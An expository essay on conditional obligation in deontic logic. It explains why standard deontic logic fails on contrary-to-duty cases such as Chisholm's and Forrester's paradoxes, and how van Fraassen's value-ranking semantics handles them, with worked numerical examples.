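# Conditional Obligation in Deontic Logic: Van Fraassen's Account and the Contrary-to-Duty Problem

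## What is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and why can standard deontic logic not express one?

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and which statements about what ought to be follow from which others. Some obligations are unconditional, such as the duty not to steal. Others hold only under a condition, and logicians have had trouble since the 1950s with those that arise because someone has broken a rule. For example, a thief has a duty to make restitution only because he has stolen. In *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1972) used these two duties as an example of something that the deontic logic of the day could not state, and built a new logic in which every obligation is relative to a condition.

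The duty to make restitution is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means that its condition can hold only if someone violates another duty, called the primary obligation. Without such obligations, a code of conduct would give no guidance after the first violation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday examples that someone who has hurt a friend should apologise and that a borrower who returns books late must pay a fine. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, cite contract clauses that settle what a party owes after failing to deliver, and emergency instructions for a nuclear plant crew who have already neglected a duty.

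Whether an obligation is contrary-to-duty depends on what other duties the person has. "If you go out, wear a mask" is an ordinary conditional duty for most people, but it is contrary-to-duty for someone ordered to quarantine, because that person can go out only by disobeying the order.

### System D

Van Fraassen criticized a logic most commonly called "standard deontic logic" or "system D". Hilpinen and McNamara think it is probably fair to say that, despite the name, most researchers reject at least one of its theorems on some prominent reading of "ought". It is still the standard because it is simple and well known, so people explain new systems by how they differ from it.

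System D starts from propositional logic, which joins sentences with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⊃, the material conditional. A⊃B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, then cats can fly" is true on this definition. This conditional works well in mathematics, but it causes most of the problems described below.

To this the system adds a one-place operator: O(A), read "it ought to be that A". The axioms and rules are these.

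- A1. Every tautology of propositional logic.
- A2. O(A) ⊃ ¬O(¬A).
- A3. O(A⊃B) ⊃ (O(A) ⊃ O(B)).
- R1. From A and A⊃B, infer B.
- R2. If A is a theorem, then O(A) is a theorem.

A2 excludes conflicts of duty, since it does not allow both A and not-A to be obligatory. By A3, if a conditional ought to hold and its first part ought to hold, then its second part ought to hold too. R2 makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds strange. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright left it out of *Deontic Logic* (1957), a reprint of the 1951 paper that started the modern subject. He could think of no logical argument that would settle whether to include it. Later logicians added the rule for simplicity and for continuity with the logic of necessity.

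R2 and A3 together imply a further rule, inheritance, which says that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. If B follows logically from A, then A⊃B is a theorem. By R2, O(A⊃B) is also a theorem, and by A3 so is O(A)⊃O(B). For example, if I ought to shut the door and turn off the light, then I ought to shut the door.

The usual account of when O(A) is true uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is ideal if everything in it is as it ought to be, and O(A) is true exactly when A is true in every ideal world. A2 then requires that there be at least one ideal world, since A and not-A are never both true in the same world. A3 holds because B is true in any world where both A⊃B and A are true. R2 holds because logical truths are true in every world, including the ideal ones.

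A sentence that begins with O describes only the ideal worlds, and none of them contains a thief. The duty to make restitution applies in non-ideal worlds where a theft has occurred. System D divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot single out the non-ideal worlds that contain a theft and express what ought to be done in them.

### Two translations

In system D, there are two obvious ways to write the thief's duty, which has the form "if A, then it ought to be that B". The O can apply to the whole conditional, as in O(A⊃B), or only to its consequent, as in A⊃O(B).

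Von Wright had chosen O(A⊃B), so that doing A commits a person to doing B if the implication from A to B is obligatory. Giving a promise, for example, commits one to keeping it. In 1954 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that, on this definition, doing something forbidden commits a person to every other act. Let A be "he steals", and suppose that he ought not to, which is O(¬A). The formula ¬A⊃(A⊃B) is a tautology, because A⊃B is true whenever A is false. By inheritance, O(¬A) therefore entails O(A⊃B) for any B. Stealing commits the thief to making restitution, but also to keeping the money and, in Prior's own illustration, to committing adultery. In terms of worlds, no ideal world contains a theft, so "if he steals, then B" is true in all of them simply because he does not steal.

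Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, explains Prior's objection to using O(A⊃B) to say that A commits someone to B. When a wrong act commits someone to a reparation, failing to make it is ordinarily a second wrong. A thief who keeps the money has done worse than one who returns it, but nobody thinks worse of a thief for not committing adultery. If A is theft, O(A⊃B) is true whether B is returning the money or committing adultery, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

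There are two defences of the formula. One is that the theorem is harmless when properly understood. Hansen is sympathetic to this view. If O(A) means that A is necessary for satisfying every demand in force, then refraining from theft-without-adultery is necessary because refraining from theft is. This is a sound defence of system D, but it does not justify translating "if he steals, he ought to make restitution" as O(A⊃B). On this reading the formula is true whenever theft is forbidden, whereas the English sentence specifies what he ought to do if he steals.

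The other reply is to weaken inheritance. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 that from an obligation to bring about A and B together one may infer the obligation to bring about A only when it is possible for A to fail with B true and also possible for A to fail with B false. That blocks Prior's derivation as it stands. Hansen got the paradox back by adding one irrelevant duty. Let it be obligatory not to steal and also obligatory to write a certain letter, C. The obligation to do both, O(¬A∧C), is logically equivalent to

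O((A⊃B) ∧ ((A⊃¬B) ∧ C)),

because not stealing is equivalent to the conjunction of A⊃B and A⊃¬B. Can A⊃B fail while the rest is true? Yes: he steals, does not commit adultery, and writes his letter. Can it fail while the rest is false? Yes again: he steals, does not commit adultery, and neglects his letter. So Danielsson's restricted rule applies, and out comes O(A⊃B). Anyone who has to write a letter is back with Prior's problem.

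That leaves A⊃O(B), which keeps the obligation conditional on the theft but also fails. The formula is true whenever A is false, whatever B is, so anything that does not happen commits one to everything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment*, a man is not currently standing on his head, so it follows that standing on his head commits him to giving away all his money.

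The problem is worse if A is true, because, as van Fraassen pointed out, A⊃O(B) contradicts O(¬A), A and O(¬B) taken together. All three hold in the theft example, where A says that a man steals and B that he makes restitution. He ought not to steal, so no ideal world contains theft. No ideal world contains restitution for theft either, since nothing has been stolen, and this gives O(¬B). If he does steal, A and A⊃O(B) give O(B), which A2 does not allow alongside O(¬B). So A⊃O(B) is trivially true if he doesn't steal and leads to a contradiction if he does, which is the only case it was meant to cover.

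Another defect of both formulas is that they stay true when their conditions become more specific, whereas real conditional duties may not. For any C, A⊃O(B) entails (A∧C)⊃O(B), and O(A⊃B) entails O((A∧C)⊃B). But Hilpinen and McNamara observe that if Jones ought to give notice when he comes to help, it does not follow that he ought to give notice when he comes to help and the notice will cause some disaster.

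### Chisholm's four sentences

Neither objection quite shows that system D is beyond repair. Perhaps different conditional duties call for different translations, and a careful logician could choose formula by formula. Roderick Chisholm closed off that escape in 1963 with a set of four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
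3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

In this ordinary example, the first sentence states a primary obligation, the second a duty that goes along with fulfilling it, the third a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the fourth the fact that Jones does not go. Let H stand for "Jones goes to help" and T for "Jones tells them". If we follow the English word order, with "ought" outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3, we can derive a contradiction.

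1. O(H). Sentence 1.
2. O(H⊃T). Sentence 2.
3. ¬H⊃O(¬T). Sentence 3.
4. ¬H. Sentence 4.
5. O(H)⊃O(T). From line 2, by A3.
6. O(T). From lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬T). From lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬T). From line 6, by A2.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the contradiction to two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. Line 6 follows by deontic detachment, which infers "B ought to be" from "A ought to be" and "if A, B ought to be". Line 7 follows by factual detachment, which infers "B ought to be" from the same conditional and the fact that A. O(A⊃B) supports only deontic detachment and A⊃O(B) only factual detachment, and the word-for-word translation of Chisholm's sentences uses one formula of each kind.

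Sentences 2 and 3 can each have the O in front of the conditional or inside it, so there are only four ways to translate the pair. The natural remedy is to translate both in the same way, especially since the difference in their wording looks like an accident of Chisholm's phrasing. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the sentences follow from another. If both have the O in front, sentence 3 becomes O(¬H⊃¬T), which follows from sentence 1 alone because H⊃(¬H⊃¬T) is a tautology and so O(H) implies O(¬H⊃¬T) by inheritance. This is Prior's paradox again. If both have the O inside, sentence 2 becomes H⊃O(T), which follows from sentence 4 alone, since a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.

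| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result in system D |
|---|---|---|
| O(H⊃T) | ¬H⊃O(¬T) | Contradiction |
| O(H⊃T) | O(¬H⊃¬T) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| H⊃O(T) | ¬H⊃O(¬T) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| H⊃O(T) | O(¬H⊃¬T) | Both of these redundancies |

In English the four sentences are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Jones's staying at home does not show whether his neighbours would have wanted notice, and his duty to go does not by itself determine what he should tell them if he stays. The sentences are also consistent, since a man can have these duties and still stay at home. Chisholm's case therefore provides two tests for any logic of conditional obligation, which must be able to represent the four sentences as both consistent and independent. System D can pass either test, but not both at once.

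Consistency and independence are the minimum requirements, and some authors add others. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, for example, also want a solution to give the two conditional sentences the same logical form and to work for cases that involve no actions or times.

People who believe in real moral dilemmas have their own reasons for dropping A2, the axiom that turns O(T) and O(¬T) into a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons against dropping it to solve this problem. First, Jones does not seem to be in a dilemma. He is at home, he ought not to announce a visit that he is not going to make, and it is hard to find any reason why he ought to. Second, without A2, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, a result known as deontic explosion. From O(¬T), by Prior's reasoning, we get O(T⊃B) for any B; from that and O(T), by A3, we get O(B). Third, dropping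 A2 does not remove what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. If someone ought to keep a promise and, having broken it, ought to apologise, the logic still joins the two into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

Calling ahead and going are actions, and one comes before the other, but the same formal problem arises without actions or a difference in timing. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised a version that shows this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts into a set of rules that a residential neighbourhood might have. There ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. No one does anything in these sentences, and the dogs and the signs can all be there at the same moment.

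### Gentle murder

In 1984 James William Forrester gave a shorter and more troublesome example with three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently; and Smith does murder Jones. If M stands for "Smith murders Jones" and G for "Smith murders Jones gently", the conditional can be written as M⊃O(G).

1. O(¬M). The primary obligation.
2. M⊃O(G). The contrary-to-duty obligation.
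3. M. The fact.
4. O(G). From lines 2 and 3.
5. G⊃M. A logical truth: a gentle murder is a murder.
6. O(G)⊃O(M). From line 5, by inheritance.
7. O(M). From lines 4 and 6.
8. ¬O(¬M). From line 7, by A2.

Line 8 contradicts line 1, but even without that contradiction, line 7 is alarming, because it means that Smith ought to murder Jones because he will. Chisholm's derivation got O(T) from a second conditional duty. Forrester's has no second conditional and instead uses inheritance to derive an obligation to murder from the obligation to murder gently. The thief's case has the same structure, since restitution for a theft entails a theft. If the thief ought unconditionally to make restitution, then by inheritance he ought to have stolen.

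Forrester's own argument used an extra premise. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, explains that Forrester began with O(M⊃G) and derived M⊃O(G) using the principle O(A⊃B)⊃(A⊃O(B)), which moves the O inside any conditional. This principle is not a theorem of system D, and adding it in this general form would make every broken rule produce a contradiction. O(A⊃A) is a theorem, so the principle would yield A⊃O(A), meaning that whatever happens ought to happen. Robinson (1986), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, describes the extra premise more narrowly, as a principle for adverbial detachment. The version above, close to the one in Hilpinen and McNamara, avoids the premise by starting from M⊃O(G).

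Forrester suspected that inheritance was at fault, and doubts of this kind go back to the twelfth century. Peter of Poitiers noted that a sinner who repents of a sin must be guilty of it, though someone who wills to repent does not thereby will to be guilty. If "wills" is replaced with "ought", this becomes a counterexample to inheritance. But the rule is hard to give up, because we need it, or something close to it, to infer that someone who ought to keep an appointment in New York ought to travel there. Giving it up would also not be enough. At line 4, before the argument uses inheritance, Smith already has an unconditional duty to murder Jones gently, even though Jones may have done nothing to justify any harm. The problem begins with M⊃O(G), which turns a duty for the worst case into an unconditional duty as soon as the worst case occurs.

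Joaquin proposes a different way to dissolve the puzzle. He argues that duties to act attach to imperatives such as "do not murder Jones", not to descriptions such as "Smith murders Jones". On this view, Forrester's premises are badly formed, so one duty cannot be derived from the other. Even if this works for Smith, it covers only what agents ought to do, so it does not apply to the example of the neighbourhood with dogs and warning signs, which has no agent. Joaquin grants that philosophers have not agreed on a solution to Forrester's paradox.

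### An operator with two places

An alternative was already in print when Chisholm wrote. Hansen recounts that von Wright took Prior's objection as a "real difficulty", withdrew his view that O(A⊃B) expresses conditional obligation, and introduced a new notation in 1956. (Much later he returned to the old formula.) In the 1956 notation, he took conditional obligation as basic instead of building it from O and ⊃, and wrote O(A/B) to mean that A ought to be the case given B. In *Deontic Logics*, von Wright (1967) said that his 1956 note was, as far as he knew, the first system of this two-place kind.

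Unconditional obligation becomes the special case of conditional obligation in which the condition excludes nothing. A tautology such as B⊃B is true in every world, so to say that A ought to be given B⊃B is to say that A ought to be, whatever the circumstances. Van Fraassen adopted this definition, O(A) = O(A/B⊃B), along with von Wright's demand that the O so defined obey all the laws of system D. On this view, the old logic contained nothing false, but it covered only this one condition.

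Conditional probability shows why the two-place form is more than a change of notation. When a fair die is rolled, the material conditional "if it lands six, it lands on an odd number" is false only if the die lands six, so its probability is five in six. But the probability of an odd number given a six is zero. The material conditional is probable only because its antecedent is improbable, just as O(A⊃B) is true only because A is forbidden. To find the probability given a six, we consider only the rolls that land six. Likewise, to find what is obligatory given a theft, we should consider only the worlds where the theft occurs, so that worlds without theft cannot make the conditional obligation true.

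Chisholm's sentences become O(H/B⊃B), O(T/H), O(¬T/¬H) and ¬H. The two conditional duties now have the same form, and neither contains a material conditional. The two redundancies in the table therefore no longer follow by propositional logic and the old inheritance rule. The contradiction doesn't follow either, unless the new logic has axioms that restore both kinds of detachment.

According to Hilpinen and McNamara, one of the few points on which logicians in the field are unanimous is that no combination of a one-place O and a material conditional expresses what Chisholm's third sentence means. There is less agreement about how to express it. Loewer and Belzer write in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that people have taken Chisholm's paradox to show that deontic reasoning requires a two-place operator, but others keep the one-place O and replace ⊃ with a stronger conditional.

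Notation alone does not determine which inferences are valid. In 1967 von Wright conceded that the paradoxes of his one-place logic reappeared, in adapted form, in his later two-place system. O(A/B) needs an account of what makes it true, and van Fraassen based his on the comparative value of the outcomes still possible given B.

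## How does van Fraassen define conditional obligation?

Van Fraassen starts with someone deciding today how tomorrow should turn out. In the picture behind system D, a decision either produces an ideal world or fails to. He replaces this with a scale on which each possible outcome of the decision has a value. Circumstances or earlier decisions have already settled some facts about tomorrow. If C states those facts, we can only aim for the highest values among the outcomes where C is true. O(A/C) then means roughly that, given C, getting the most value requires A.

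David Lewis (2000) uses a robbery to explain the same idea in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*. It ought not to be that someone robs you, so it also ought not to be that someone robs you and a passer-by then helps. But given the robbery, you ought to get help, because help follows in the best of the worlds that contain a robbery.

O(A/B) is true exactly when some outcome where A and B are both true has a higher value than every outcome where B is true and A is false. Given B, choosing ¬A would then rule out a value that choosing A allows. If the best A outcomes and the best ¬A outcomes given B are equally good, neither A nor ¬A is obligatory and both are permitted.

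On van Fraassen's definition, A is obligatory given B when some outcome where both are true is better than every outcome where B is true and A is false. He chose this over the simpler rule that A must be true in the best outcomes where B is true, because he wanted a rule that still worked when there is no best outcome. Suppose B is true in an endless series of outcomes with values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and A is true from the fifth outcome onwards. No outcome is best, but the fifth is better than every outcome where A is false, so A is obligatory given B.

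Because the rule compares only the highest values on each side, it seems to favour long shots. Van Fraassen asks whether gambling is the most moral pursuit, given that a gambler who wins a fortune could become an unrivalled philanthropist. He answers that the values must already take likelihood into account, as in decision theory. A gambler who loses his wages has wronged his dependents even if he would have spent all his winnings on them.

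He gives no formula for this. The obvious one, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, fails because the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a man can keep his wages, worth 10 to his family, or bet them on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a win worth 1,000. The formula reduces the win to 1, so he ought to keep the wages. But if we divide keeping the wages into twenty equally likely outcomes, according to tomorrow's weather, each is worth only 0.5 and he ought to bet. A better method gives every outcome of a choice the average value of that choice, weighted by probability. This is 10 for keeping the wages and 1 for betting, however finely we divide the outcomes. The drawback is that winning the bet and losing it then have the same value.

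### Two examples in numbers

The thief's two duties, which system D could not express together, need only four outcomes.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No theft, no payment | 10 |
| No theft, but a payment | 9 |
| Theft with restitution | 4 |
| Theft without restitution | 1 |

Three obligations hold on these values.

- O(no theft). The best outcome without theft is worth 10 and the best with theft is worth 4.
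- O(restitution/theft). Among the outcomes with theft, the best with restitution is worth 4 and the best without it is worth 1.
- O(no restitution). The best outcome without any payment is worth 10 and the best with one is worth 9.

The second and third obligations require opposite things, but they do not contradict each other because their conditions differ. Unlike the old formula O(A⊃B), the rule does not also imply that the thief ought to keep the money. O(no restitution/theft) is false because 1 is not higher than 4.

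Van Fraassen uses a similar ranking in a footnote to show that a condition cannot always be weakened, contrary to a theorem of Nicholas Rescher's system that allows the step from O(A/B) to O(A/B∨C). Restitution is obligatory given theft but not given "theft or no theft", because the best outcome under the weaker condition is one in which nobody steals or pays anything.

Chisholm's example also has four outcomes. Jones can go to help his neighbours or stay at home, and in either case he can tell them he is coming or not. Let the values be 10 if he goes and tells them, 7 if he goes without telling them, 5 if he does neither, and 2 if he tells them and stays at home. He ought to go, because 10 is higher than 5. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, because 10 is higher than 7. Given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them, because 5 is higher than 2. These obligations depend only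 on the ranking of the outcomes, so they all still hold if he stays at home. Chisholm's four sentences are therefore consistent.

They are also independent. Each of the last three columns below changes the values so that one obligation fails and the other two still hold. The obligations also do not entail that Jones stays at home, since all three can hold when he goes.

| Outcome | All three hold | "He ought to go" fails | "If he goes, he ought to tell" fails | "If he stays, he ought not to tell" fails |
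|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Goes without telling | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Does neither | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Tells without going | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Xavier Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gives a similar model that ranks going and telling highest and telling without going lowest. He points out that it works only because two familiar inferences fail in it. One is factual detachment. In the original column, Jones unconditionally ought to tell his neighbours, because 10 is higher than 7. If we could infer from his staying at home that he also has an unconditional duty not to tell them, he would have two contradictory duties. Van Fraassen supplies a separate rule for what Jones should actually do once he is at home. The other inference is strengthening the condition. If an unconditional duty to tell them held under every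 added condition, it would still hold given that he stays at home, when he ought not to tell them.

### The formal model

The full definition keeps the value rule and makes it more general. A model has a set of worlds and a set of values. For each world there is an ordering of values, and an assignment that gives every world a set of those values, which may be empty. The ordering is linear, meaning that of any two different values one is higher, and that if u is higher than v and v is higher than w, then u is higher than w. At least one world must have at least one value. O(A/B) is true at a world α when both of these conditions hold:

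1. There is a world β in which A∧B is true, and β has some value w.
2. By α's ordering, w is higher than every value of every world in which ¬A∧B is true.

Both steps use the values that α's assignment gives. The numerical examples are the special case in which each world has exactly one value and every world has the same ordering and assignment.

The model allows for three things that the examples do not need. The first is an endless series of better and better outcomes. Van Fraassen thought that allowing only finitely many values would probably make the logic non-compact. A logic is compact if an infinite set of sentences can all be true together whenever every finite part of the set can. For example, an infinite list of sentences could require a second value above the first, a third above the second, and so on. Finitely many values would be enough for any finite part of the list, but not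 for the whole list.

Van Fraassen also allows a world to have several values. He does this for generality and thinks it makes no difference to the logic. Lewis suggests that we may want to rank the separate values a world realises without combining them into one score. But he doubts that this helps, because values too diverse to combine may also be too diverse to rank.

Letting a world have several values also makes a difference only when some world's set of values has no highest member. Only high values matter under the rule, so a world with the values 10 and −50 counts exactly like a world with the value 10 alone, and the highest member of any set could replace the whole set. For a set with no highest member, suppose a world has the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each of its rivals has just one of those values, with every value belonging to some rival. The world has a higher value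 than any single rival, but none of its values is higher than those of all its rivals together. Lewis was not convinced that anyone needs such cases.

Finally, the ordering and the assignment can differ from world to world. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a pay-off machine from the philosopher Lawrence Powers's thought experiments, which someone may have reprogrammed by tomorrow. If the facts about the machine help to determine which outcomes are valuable, the ranking of outcomes will differ between worlds where those facts differ. If every world had the same ordering and assignment, anything obligatory in one world would be obligatory in all of them, including the best. The logic would then need an extra axiom such as O(B)⊃O(O(B)), which says that whatever ought to be the case ought to be obligatory.

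### John and Suzy Mae

Powers also supplied the example that van Fraassen used against strengthening the condition. John Doe and Suzy Mae have violated a primary obligation, so John ought to marry her. But John has also shot Suzy Mae, so he cannot marry her and no longer has a duty to. Van Fraassen thought such cases were common. For example, people should answer questions truthfully, but not when a truthful answer would help a crime to succeed. Judith DeCew's *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (1978) gives an example without wrongdoing. Smith has borrowed $50 from Jones and ought to repay it, but not if Jones forgives the loan.

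Hilpinen and McNamara report that almost all logicians reject strengthening for conditional duties like Chisholm's, but an axiom in von Wright's later work implies it. Under this axiom, if A and B both ought to be the case given C∨D, then each ought to be the case given C, and each given D. To see the problem, let C now stand for the first wrong, S for the shooting and M for the marriage.

1. O(M/C). Given the first wrong, John ought to marry Suzy Mae.
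2. C is logically equivalent to (C∧S)∨(C∧¬S), since he either shoots her or does not.
3. O(M/(C∧S)∨(C∧¬S)). From lines 1 and 2.
4. O(M/C∧S). From line 3, by von Wright's axiom, with M in place of both A and B.

So John ought to marry the woman he has shot. Van Fraassen believed that von Wright's 1956 axioms, combined with inheritance, had the same result. By inheritance, O(M/C) implies O(¬S∨M/C). He restated one of the axioms as an equivalence between O(A∨B/C) and O(A/C)∧O(B/C∧¬A). If A is ¬S and B is M, this again gives O(M/C∧S).

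This second derivation has a mistake in it. The restated axiom also gives O(¬S/C), and any other sentence could have taken the place of ¬S, so a single obligation would make everything obligatory. Von Wright's axiom was about permission. It said that A and B together are permitted given C exactly when A is permitted given C and B is permitted given C and A. When we rewrite it in terms of obligation, the "and" between its two parts becomes "or":

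O(A∨B/C) ≡ O(A/C) ∨ O(B/C∧¬A).

Under von Wright's earlier axiom, John's duty to marry Suzy Mae implies only that either he ought not to shoot her or he ought to marry her if he does. Since he ought not to shoot her, it doesn't follow that he ought to marry her if he does. Van Fraassen's objection therefore succeeds only against von Wright's later axiom.

The value rule blocks strengthening directly. Suppose that, after the first wrong, the possible outcomes have these values.

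| Outcome, given C | Value |
|---|---|
| John does not shoot her and marries her | 6 |
| John does not shoot her and does not marry her | 3 |
| John shoots her and does not marry her | 0 |

Given C, John ought to marry her, because 6 is higher than 3. Given C and the shooting, no outcome includes a marriage. O(M/C∧S) is therefore false, because it requires an outcome with a marriage to have a higher value than the outcomes without one.

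Strengthening can also fail when the agent can still carry out the duty. In DeCew's example, let repayment be worth 8 and non-payment 2 if Jones does not forgive the loan, and let both be worth 7 if he does. Given the loan, Smith ought to repay it, because the best outcome with repayment is worth 8 and the best without it is worth 7. Given the loan and Jones's forgiveness, Smith may do either, because the outcome worth 8 is excluded and both remaining outcomes are worth 7.

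But strengthening the condition can cancel an obligation only if the added circumstance ought not to arise. Suppose that O(A/B) holds and that, given B, there is no obligation for C to be false. Then some outcome with C is at least as good as the outcome that made A obligatory. This outcome with C is better than every outcome without A, so A must be true in it, and O(A/B∧C) holds too. The corrected version of von Wright's 1956 axiom, which the value rule makes valid, implies the same limit.

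The limit makes sense for a shooting but is awkward for a loan. In the numbers above, the best outcome without forgiveness is worth 8 and the best with it is worth 7, so Jones ought not to forgive the debt. If we raise the 7 to 9, the loan alone no longer makes repayment obligatory. No choice of numbers makes repayment obligatory at first, lets forgiveness cancel that obligation, and also permits Jones to forgive.

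### The Good Samaritan

Van Fraassen rejected strengthening but kept inheritance, provided that the condition stays the same. In *Acts, the Logic of Obligation, and Deontic Calculi* (1967), Hector-Neri Castañeda presented a version of the Good Samaritan paradox that seemed to show inheritance was false. In this version, Benjamin robs Robert, and Arthur ought to bandage Robert's wounds.

1. Robert is the man whom Benjamin robs.
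2. It ought to be that Arthur bandages Robert.
3. It ought to be that Arthur bandages the man whom Benjamin robs. From lines 1 and 2.
4. If Arthur bandages the man whom Benjamin robs, then Benjamin robs someone. A logical truth.
5. It ought to be that Benjamin robs someone. From lines 3 and 4, by inheritance.

Van Fraassen traces the absurdity of line 5 to line 3, although the last step looks like the mistake. We reach line 3 by replacing "Robert" with "the man whom Benjamin robs" inside a statement about what ought to be. It is a logical truth that if Robert is the man whom Benjamin robs, and Arthur bandages Robert, then Arthur bandages the man whom Benjamin robs. But line 2 states only that Arthur ought to bandage Robert, so deriving line 3 requires a stronger principle: if A and B together imply C, then A and O(B) together imply O(C).

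System D rightly excludes that principle, which would make every true sentence obligatory. Let B be any tautology and let C be the same sentence as A. Then O(B) is a theorem, and A and B together imply C, so whenever A is true, the principle makes A obligatory. If Benjamin robs someone, it would follow from that alone that he ought to.

Van Fraassen agrees that, in one sense, Arthur ought to bandage the man whom Benjamin robs. His two-place operator expresses this sense by keeping the identity as a condition. If Arthur ought to bandage Robert, given that Robert is the man whom Benjamin robs, then under the same condition he ought to bandage the man whom Benjamin robs. This follows because, in van Fraassen's logic, O(A/B) implies O(A∧C/B) whenever A and B together imply C.

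Inheritance still applies, so it follows that Benjamin ought to rob someone, given that Robert is the man whom he robs. This is trivial, because Benjamin robs someone in every outcome that meets the condition. The rule makes almost every condition obligatory given itself, which van Fraassen later counts as a weakness. It does not follow that Benjamin has an unconditional obligation to rob someone. Deriving that would require dropping the condition, and van Fraassen insists that doing so at any point makes the argument invalid. Similarly, Arthur may have a duty to help a robbery victim given that there has been a robbery, without having any such duty unconditionally.

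A more common reply is to keep the old one-place operator and look for an ambiguity in line 3. James Tomberlin and Frank McGuinness's *"Because" and Good Samaritans* discusses this reply using another of Castañeda's examples. Bob owes Al $500 and will murder him in a week, so it seems that Bob ought to pay $500 to the man he will murder. This could mean that it ought to be that there is a man whom Bob will murder and pay, which is false. It could also mean that there is a man whom Bob will murder, and that Bob ought to pay him. This second reading is true, but the murder is outside the scope of the "ought", so inheritance cannot be used to derive that Bob ought to murder Al.

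This reply fits Bob's case better than it fits van Fraassen's example. Bob owes Al the money whether or not he is going to murder Al, so there is no reason to make the debt conditional on the murder. Arthur's duty does depend on the robbery, because Robert needs bandages only as a result of it. To express that dependence, we need a conditional obligation as well as a careful reading of "the man whom Benjamin robs".

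Tomberlin and McGuinness also look for a case that the common reply might not cover. A robber has stabbed Sue, and only Mary is there to help. It seems that it ought to be that Mary helps Sue because Sue has been stabbed. But "Mary helps Sue because Sue has been stabbed" implies that Sue has been stabbed, so by inheritance the stabbing would seem to be obligatory too. They conjecture that the "ought" sentence is ambiguous in the same way as the one about Bob, since the "ought" may cover the stabbing or only the help and its connection with the stabbing. They also note that "given that Sue has been stabbed, Mary helps her" does not imply that anyone has stabbed Sue. Van Fraassen's conditions work the same way, since O(A/B) can be true when B is false.

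Castañeda answered van Fraassen in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* (1981), which is not Hansen's work of the same name. He argued that in ordinary English statements about what someone ought to do, we can replace one name or description with another for the same thing, even if we cannot always do so in statements about necessity and possibility. For example, suppose Carrió is obliged to pay $1,000 to the owner of the apartment he is renting. If that apartment is the residence with a famous portrait of the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, then he is obliged to pay $1,000 to the owner of the residence with the portrait.

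The rent inference is clearly valid as people ordinarily understand it, and they make it without adding a condition about the portrait. This counts against van Fraassen's claim that the condition can never be left out. It does not count against inheritance, because the common reply explains the example while keeping that rule. On that reply, someone owns the residence with the portrait and Carrió ought to pay that person, but it does not follow that the portrait ought to be there.

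Castañeda preferred a more radical remedy, holding that deontic logic needs two kinds of sentence, one for the circumstances in which a duty applies and another for the actions it requires. In "Arthur is obliged to bandage the man whom Benjamin robs", bandaging is the required action and the robbery is only a circumstance, so the robbery is not itself obligatory. Van Fraassen's notation also separates the two when the robbery is to the right of the stroke, but it allows the same sentence on either side.

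## When does a conditional obligation tell someone what to do?

Suppose Jones stays at home, and if he stays at home, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Most people would conclude that he ought not to tell them. This inference is factual detachment, which in the two-place notation derives O(A) from O(A/B) and B. Deontic detachment instead derives O(A) from O(A/B) and O(B).

If a logic has both deontic and factual detachment, Chisholm's contradiction still arises in the two-place notation. Let H be "Jones goes" and T be "he tells them". Then O(H) and O(T/H) give O(T) by deontic detachment, while ¬H and O(¬T/¬H) give O(¬T) by factual detachment.

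Van Fraassen's logic, like system D, does not allow O(T) and O(¬T) to hold together, so it cannot contain both rules. His value rule makes deontic detachment valid. Suppose O(B) and O(A/B) hold. Then some outcome x with B is better than every outcome without B, and some outcome y with both A and B is better than every outcome with B but without A. If y is at least as good as x, then y is also better than every outcome without B, and so better than every outcome without A. If x is better than y, then x must include A, because y is better than every outcome with B that lacks A, and x is therefore better than every outcome without A. O(A) is true in both cases.

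Factual detachment fails, as the earlier values for Jones's case showed. Even when he stays at home, O(T) is true and O(¬T) is false, because 10 is higher than 7. But if he stayed at home and acted on O(T), he would announce a visit that he was not going to make, which is the worst of the four outcomes. Van Fraassen's theory is an ordering account, which means that it derives obligations from a ranking of outcomes or worlds by value. It has to explain why Jones should act on O(¬T/¬H) instead.

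### Total evidence

Van Fraassen thought the case of John and Suzy Mae showed why factual detachment fails. The first wrong did occur, but because of the shooting John has no duty to marry her.

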